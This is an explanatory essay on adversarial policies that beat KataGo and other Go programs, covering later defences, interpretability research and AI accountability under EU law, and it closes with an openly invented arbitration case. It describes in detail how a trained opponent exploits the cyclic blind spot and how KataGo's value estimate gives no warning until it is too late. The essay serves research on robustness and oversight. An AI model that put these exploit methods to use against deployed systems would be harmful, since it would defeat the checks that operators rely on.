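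### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to exploit errors in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's policy network to predict the replies. The researchers could therefore run the network on any position, but they didn't use its weights. As the adversary improved, they had it play later versions of KataGo, and then versions that searched more.

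The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against this patched version and got a very different attack.

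In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The new adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the adversary eventually captures it.

This *cyclic attack* won all 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it far stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary nonetheless plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs.

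One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and could win even after giving the bot nine handicap stones. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, cyclic attacks also work against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

### KataGo's forecast while it was losing

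For most of a game it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games, the estimate swung wildly before collapsing.

Wang and colleagues measured the error in win predictions with binary cross-entropy, −ln(p), where p is the probability forecast for the actual result. A player who predicts a win with 99% confidence and loses has an error of −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6, compared with 0.69 for one who predicts a 50% chance of winning. In the games KataGo lost, its average error stayed high until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

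Anyone watching the value estimate would therefore have been reassured for most of the game. KataGo's value head had learned to predict games between copies of KataGo, which hardly ever produced such rings. Comparing its evaluations before and after each move would have shown the sudden drop, but only after a game had reached the position, when it was usually too late.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

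Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first of their own, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring points, whereas a transformer's attention heads can link distant points directly.

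| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

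The defences had some effect. The fresh adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games once the defended program searched 4,096 positions, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a 27% win rate for the attack in the first row at 65,536 positions. The program that went through nine rounds also rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against. But small changes in the shape and contents of the rings defeated it again, so it hadn't learned a general defence against them. A person who understands the trick can handle all these variants about equally well.

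The *gift attack* exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

Nobody seems to have published a test of KataGo's newest networks against newly trained adversaries. KataGo's training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and AI Sensei reports that the new transformer networks misread complicated fights less often. Tseng and colleagues' last result is a reason not to assume that switching to transformers removes the cyclic flaw. *ResTNet* (2024) had more success with a network that mixes convolution and transformer blocks, but Tseng and colleagues point out that this network was still vulnerable and was tested on cyclic positions from the original attack.

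A different kind of case came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In the second game Shin kept the position simple and protected the lead, which is ordinary handicap strategy.

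### Looking for the cause

After finding the attack, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Those channels also differed between the original network and one trained to resist the attack.

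This is a promising lead, but only a correlation. Activation patching could test it, for example by copying those channels from the resistant network and checking whether the value estimate becomes more accurate. Even a positive result would show only where the error arises, without explaining what the network computes there.

According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developer has proposed that the convolutional network may have learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups. For instance, if each stone passed a count of liberties to its neighbours, a count could travel round a ring of stones back to its starting point and make the ring look safer than it is. The transformer also lost, so convolution isn't necessary for the flaw, though a transformer could learn a local method too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training, in which an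 agent only meets an opponent that shares its blind spots, but none of these explanations comes from tracing the computation.

### Who found which error

The errors that researchers have studied most closely came to light in different ways:

| Error | What revealed it | Access used | What inspection of the internals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's inconsistent evaluations | Equivalent positions | Outputs | Nothing so far |
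| Mistakes in Chomp and Connect Four | Exact solvers | Outputs | Nothing so far |
| KataGo's cyclic flaw | A trained opponent | Outputs on any position | A possible location, afterwards |
| Leela's forgotten puzzles | Known solutions and the policy at each layer | Activations | A partial explanation and repair |
| The Sokoban agent's choice of a longer route | The mechanism for building paths | Weights and activations | The prediction itself |

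Inspection came first only in Sokoban, where the agent's three layers have 96 channels in total. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked is much larger, with 40 blocks of 256 channels each. Inspection hasn't repaired KataGo either. The defences added examples of the attack to its training or changed its architecture, and didn't draw on anything researchers had learned about layer 26.

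Inspection's failure to predict KataGo's flaw is weak evidence that it couldn't have done so, because hardly anyone had tried inspecting KataGo before the flaw was known. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, writing after the attack, hoped that researchers would work out KataGo's algorithm but presumed that the network was too large for existing methods. Tomlin and colleagues did probe a vulnerable program, ELF OpenGo, but they looked for terms that people use when commenting on human games, where large rings under attack are rare. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* concentrated on ladders, a kind of zigzag chase. It assumed that a strong network needs to count a group's liberties whatever the group's size and shape, which the cyclic attack calls into question.

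Access to the internals would not have been enough, though. Anyone who set up a ring on the board could have seen the mistaken value estimate without special tools, but people had not thought to try one. The adversary found the ring because it was trained only to win. Similarly, the wrong goals of the maze and CoinRun agents showed only when someone moved the cheese or the coin.

Inspection could suggest new attacks if researchers recovered the method KataGo uses to judge whether a group is safe, because they could then work out which shapes would make it fail. They could also check whether a defence has corrected that method or only taught the network to recognise more examples, without training a new adversary each time. For a fair comparison, researchers would give two teams the same new network and the same amount of computing, let only one team inspect the network's internals, and count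 the errors each found. Nobody seems to have done this with a game-playing agent.

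## Whether inspection makes a deployed system accountable

KataGo's developer changed the program's training after the cyclic attack, but nobody could have demanded the change. The program had only lost some games of Go. The stakes are higher when a learned policy runs a cooling plant or a model's score leads a lender to refuse someone a loan. People who want such systems to be accountable often ask to have them inspected, assuming that if experts can explain a network, somebody will have to answer for what it does.

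### What a forum needs from an explanation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor is a person or an organisation. A network can't fill that role, because it owes nobody a justification and can't pay a fine. When a network makes a harmful choice, the actor has to be someone who built, sold or used it.

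Applied to neural networks, Bovens's definition implies five conditions for a technical explanation. The explanation has to be faithful, or the forum will judge reasons that played no part in the decision. It also has to cover the particular decision being judged, whereas much of what researchers know about networks is an average over many inputs. Cutting the main look-ahead connection in Leela had a large effect in only a little over a tenth of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues studied, so a forum learns little about a particular move from knowing that the connection exists.

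The forum must also be able to contest the explanation, which requires a test that the explanation could fail. To run that test, the forum or its experts need independent access to the network and its records. Otherwise the actor decides what evidence is available, as DecodeChess does by keeping its algorithm secret.

Finally, someone has to bear the consequences. Deciding who is often difficult because many people contribute to a system, which Bovens discusses as the "problem of many hands". Volunteers lend their computers to generate Leela's training games, programmers decide how it trains, a company might build the network into an app, and a customer chooses the settings. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, the person at the top, or each person for their own part, and inspecting the network's weights doesn't show which of these is fair.

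Explanations can do well by scientific standards and still not meet all these conditions. Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and collaborators propose judging explanations by their accuracy, completeness, consistency, testability and ease of understanding, according to the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026). Those criteria cover faithfulness and much of what a forum needs to contest an explanation, but not who gets access or who answers for the result. The researchers also say that understanding a model doesn't make it safe.

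### Learned policies in use

Since 2023, players of the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* have been able to race against GT Sophy, an agent Sony trained by reinforcement learning. Anyone can play chess against Leela's policy network on Lichess. If either agent makes a mistake, its opponent may win a race or game they might otherwise have lost.

Companies have also used similar methods outside games. Loon, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, used a learned policy to steer internet balloons in the stratosphere by moving them up or down into different winds. DeepMind reported in 2022 that MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, had chosen compression settings that cut the data needed for YouTube videos by an average of 4%. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports tests of an agent in two real facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%.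 A cooling agent's mistake could damage equipment and would be harder to notice than the loss of a queen in chess.

### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some, sets strict rules for high-risk ones, requires transparency from others and leaves the rest unregulated (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I), or because it serves a listed purpose, such as credit scoring or recruitment (Annex III). Playing chess or Go is not a listed purpose, so the high-risk rules do not cover most game engines.

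Three articles of the Act matter most for explanations. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, postponed two of them:

| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and must supply instructions that state the system's limits | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
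| 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, including by overriding or stopping it | The same dates |
| 86 | An organisation that bases a decision on a high-risk system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to a person it seriously affects | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 13 and 14 were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes, on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. Article 86 kept its date because the amendments don't mention it. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the amendments don't change the dates of any obligations they don't mention.

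Article 86 may achieve little before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption also seems to cover requests under Article 86, so a person refused a loan in December 2026 may not be able to rely on that article.

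Article 86 also doesn't cover the systems that most resemble game-playing agents. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III, and agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that it excludes safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity, heating and road traffic. An agent that controls cooling might not count as a safety component, because under the 2026 amendments a system used only to optimise performance doesn't, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The distinction can matter even in chess. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a tournament in Moscow. Software that keeps a robot's arm away from people's hands could be a safety component, but the engine that picks the moves would not be.

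EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a woman in Austria had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The company might meet the requirement by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' rights.

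The ruling calls for an explanation that is both faithful and understandable, and it recognizes that a complete record can be too hard to understand. It doesn't require anyone to look inside a network. Telling CK how a higher income would have changed her score is much like taking a knight off the board and evaluating the position again. This test can be accurate for her case and could help her challenge an error in her data, but it doesn't show how the model reached the score.

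The amended AI Act does more to provide independent access. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the company. Under powers the European Union added in 2026, the Commission's AI Office can carry out inspections for the systems it directly supervises and impose daily penalties on a company that gives incomplete answers. If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to disclose known failure modes and allow technical access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

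It is still unclear how much interpretability Article 13 requires. The European standards organisations missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

### What inspection adds to outputs

The case for inspection is that a system's outputs can hide what it is able to do and why it fails. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the network seems never to have found the solution, judging by its final move, but a middle layer had ranked that solution first. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that models may have capabilities that their outputs don't reflect. This would matter to a forum because a company could truthfully say that its engine hadn't played a mate in two, but would be wrong to add that nothing in the network pointed to the mate.

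Inspection can also guide repairs. Researchers adjusted the weights that maintain the Sokoban agent's plans so that the plans extended to larger boards. For language models, Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box* reports that teams can remove circuits that cause biased or unwanted outputs without damaging overall performance, and can check whether a model has memorised sensitive data. The article compares the method to looking into a house through a keyhole.

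A sceptic can reply that simpler tools achieve much of what inspection does. Reading the value estimate after each legal move reveals most of the forgotten solutions and needs only the network's outputs. Leela's ordinary search, which doesn't depend on inspection, also corrects more of these errors than steering does.

But neither of those tools explains why the policy went wrong. If a general preference for safe play is the cause, the network may make similar mistakes in positions that nobody has tested, and a product that can't run a search will keep making them. The steering experiment only partly supports this explanation, so investigators can follow it up but shouldn't rely on it.

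### Who chooses the explanation

A more serious objection is that the company under scrutiny usually chooses the explanation. The many saliency methods often produce maps that disagree. Suppose a company tries five of them on a bad decision, and each has a 20% chance of producing a map that looks reassuring for no good reason. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one map looks reassuring is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The company could publish that map without saying anything false.

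Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a different basis for accountability, in which the company proves that it followed a fixed procedure. Publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, they argue. In outline, the procedure works like this:

1. Before using the system, the company publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters calculated from the program. The string doesn't reveal the program, but a different program would not match it.
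2. The company makes similar commitments to the inputs of each decision, and to the source of any random numbers.
3. After a decision, it supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*. This shows that the committed program, given the committed input, produces the announced result, without revealing the program or the input.
4. If there is a dispute, a court can order the company to reveal what it committed to.

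For a game engine, this would expose a company that secretly replaced the network after a loss. Commitments could also address the problem of the five maps, if the company had to name its explanation method in advance. The random numbers matter because some engines choose among good moves partly at random, and a company could otherwise rerun a decision until it got a convenient result.

Defenders of inspection can fairly reply that a company can follow a bad rule perfectly. KataGo would have passed all four steps in every game it lost to the cyclic attack. Kroll and colleagues accept that following a procedure correctly isn't enough, and want designers to build systems so that others can verify further properties, such as fairness. The proof that a small decision tree never loses simplified Pong verifies such a property, but nobody has proved anything comparable about a network that plays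 chess or Go at full strength.

### When everything is public

Leela and KataGo are about as transparent as neural networks get, since their code, weights and training games are public. Yet KataGo's most serious flaw stayed hidden until researchers trained an opponent to find it. In *Seeing Without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) warn that transparency can favour seeing a system over understanding it. They also argue that transparency achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what it reveals, and that a system may change after people inspect it. They propose examining people and technology together, because inspecting the algorithm alone leaves out those who design, run and profit from it.

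Public weights allowed outsiders to find the flaw and test the defences without asking permission. This is a good argument for independent access but a weak one for interpretability, since the attackers didn't use the weights.

Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that the concept is poorly defined and that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake. They want to know whether a decision was justified or whether a system discriminates, and they can often find out in other ways, such as by examining the system's results or training data. Chess players similarly trust Stockfish because it wins, though hardly any of them could explain its network.

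KataGo shows the weakness of this argument, because it had an excellent record too. A record of success covers only the situations that have come up, and an adversary or a new environment can produce others. But this doesn't refute Krishnan, since another behavioural test exposed the problem. Rudin avoids part of the dispute by proposing to replace the opaque model with a readable one where a good one exists.

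My own reading of the exchange would be out of place in a court, but one legal point follows from it.

Courts in negligence cases commonly ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the harm. Once a method for finding a type of error is published and affordable, it is harder for a company to claim that it couldn't have known. Inspection can therefore affect who is to blame, though it can't settle the question. The same is true of consistency checks and trained adversaries, which are often cheaper.

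### "Only mildly useful for AI safety"

One of the most cautious assessments of inspection comes from Erik Jenner, a co-author of the 2024 look-ahead study. In personal reflections accompanying its release, Jenner found the results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety", and warned that the other co-authors might not endorse these views.

Jenner had expected that finding search in Leela would come with understanding the network, but evidence of look-ahead was surprisingly easy to get, and the team still knew very little about how Leela works. Jenner was sceptical that a vague, high-level understanding would be directly useful for safety. A probe might be a quicker way to locate the parts of a network that matter. Safety researchers also worry mostly about a general search procedure with an explicitly stored goal, which somebody could find and perhaps replace, and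 Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela contains such a procedure.

The project took three to four months of full-time work by someone new to interpretability, and Jenner thought that another three might produce a more meaningful account of Leela's look-ahead. So the verdict partly reflected how far one short project had got. Later work on the same network supports the verdict in one way, since the network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. But it also makes the verdict look slightly too harsh, because that line of research produced the forgotten puzzles, which a developer could use to find and reduce real errors.

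### The dispute over "clean" networks

How useful inspection can be depends on how understandable networks are, and interpretability researchers disagree about this more openly than they used to. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and would instead work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on them.

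The opposite view, that the "black box" might be easy to open, attracted wide attention in October 2026. Press reports of it go back to one 26,000-word essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents the view as a working hypothesis. Many researchers believe that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that these concepts have to be untangled before anything can be studied. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata argues that researchers misread such cases. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

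Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately and calls them *poles*. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but says the new percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

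Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton and Cammarata had worked together on the CoinRun study, so they disagree despite having used the same methods on the same agent. In South Africa, experts consulted for *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026) said that the findings were unverified.

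Part of the disagreement is about what the numbers measure. A neuron can have a clear function while its contribution to a particular decision remains unknown. Goodfire's companion paper in November tested how many neurons a decision needs. For each word, it kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 available neurons in each layer of one model, or about 7.8%, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

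The number of unexplained neurons matters more to an investigator than the percentage. If 2–4% of the 320 neurons were not understood, every layer would have 6 to 13 unexplained neurons for every word. The other 300 or so would have labels, but someone would still have to summarise how they interact, and the summary could leave out something important. Cammarata suggests running experiments on neurons and circuits "at agentic scale". According to Newsroom America, the physicist Mario Krenn similarly hopes that AI tools will break down solutions that people can't follow into manageable parts. A forum would then have to check the explanations produced by a second AI system.

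Money is also involved. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to want the hypothesis tested by people with no stake in the result, though it doesn't make the hypothesis wrong.

None of these measurements come from a chess or Go network. The Sokoban agent fits the hypothesis fairly well, since its plans are visible in individual channels, but its network is far smaller than KataGo's.

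### An inquiry into one bad move

This case is invented, but the position and the network's numbers come from the forgotten puzzle with a mate on f1. A company enters a phone version of Leela in a match with a €100,000 prize. The company has switched off the search to save battery, so the engine plays whatever move the policy ranks first. In the deciding game, the engine could force mate by capturing on f1, but it retreats its queen and loses. The sponsors who paid for the entry take the company to arbitration.

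Their expert runs the network on the positions after both moves. The value head estimates the engine's chance of winning at 99.8% after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat. By these estimates, the retreat cost 0.995 × €100,000 = €99,500 in expected prize money. The sponsors argue that the engine knew the right move but gave up a near-certain win.

That would be misleading. During the game, the network ran once per move, on the current position, and its value head gave that position only a 1.4% chance of winning. The expert was the first to compute the 99.8% figure. The figures show that a check requiring little computation was available, which reflects on the company's design rather than the engine's knowledge.

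The expert could then use the other methods on the same position:

| Method | What it could tell the investigators | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy read at each layer | The capture had a probability of 88.3% at layer 12 and 5.8% at the end | What pushed it down |
| Ablation | Cutting one look-ahead connection lowers the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0% | Why other parts of the network outweighed look-ahead |
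| Steering | Whether giving less weight to the opponent's threats restores the capture | Whether that preference normally causes the error |
| Saliency map | Which pieces affect the choice | How they affect it |
| Probe | Whether a layer contains information about the coming mate | Whether the policy uses it |
| Readable copy | Simple rules that often lead to the same moves | Whether the network follows those rules here |
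| Written explanation | Possible reasons in words that the arbitrators can follow | Whether any of them caused the move |

The first two rows give the arbitrators good evidence that the solution was present in the network and lost in the last layers, but they don't show that anyone was at fault.

The investigators need logs that record the exact version of the network that ran, the full input (including earlier positions), the search settings, and whether the engine always played its top move or sometimes chose at random. If the company has updated the app since the match and kept no record, the expert may be analysing a different network. A commitment to the network, published before the match, would settle whether it is the same one.

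Tests can show how common the error is and what would have prevented it. The expert could replay the game with the search on and measure how much battery the search uses. The company might also have run the value head on every legal move and raised an alarm when it strongly disagreed with the policy. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head prefers the right move to the one played, but this doesn't show how often such an alarm would be false. Suppose the engine makes this error once in 1,000 moves, and the alarm goes off for 97% of the errors and 2% of the other moves. In 100,000 moves, the alarm would be correct 97 times and false 1,998 times, so fewer than 5% of alarms would be correct. Even so, a short search after every alarm might use little battery, because the alarm would go off on only about 2% of moves. Running the network on every legal move would use more, since a typical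 position has about 35.

Only people and their documents can show who decided to switch off the search, whether that person knew that the network misses forced mates without it, what the company promised the sponsors, and who approved the release. An engineer may have warned about the problem, and a manager may have overruled the warning to meet a deadline. Or the sponsors may have asked for a version that would not drain the phone, and accepted in writing that it would play worse. The arbitrators would probably reach opposite decisions in these two cases, although the network's weights and activations would be identical.
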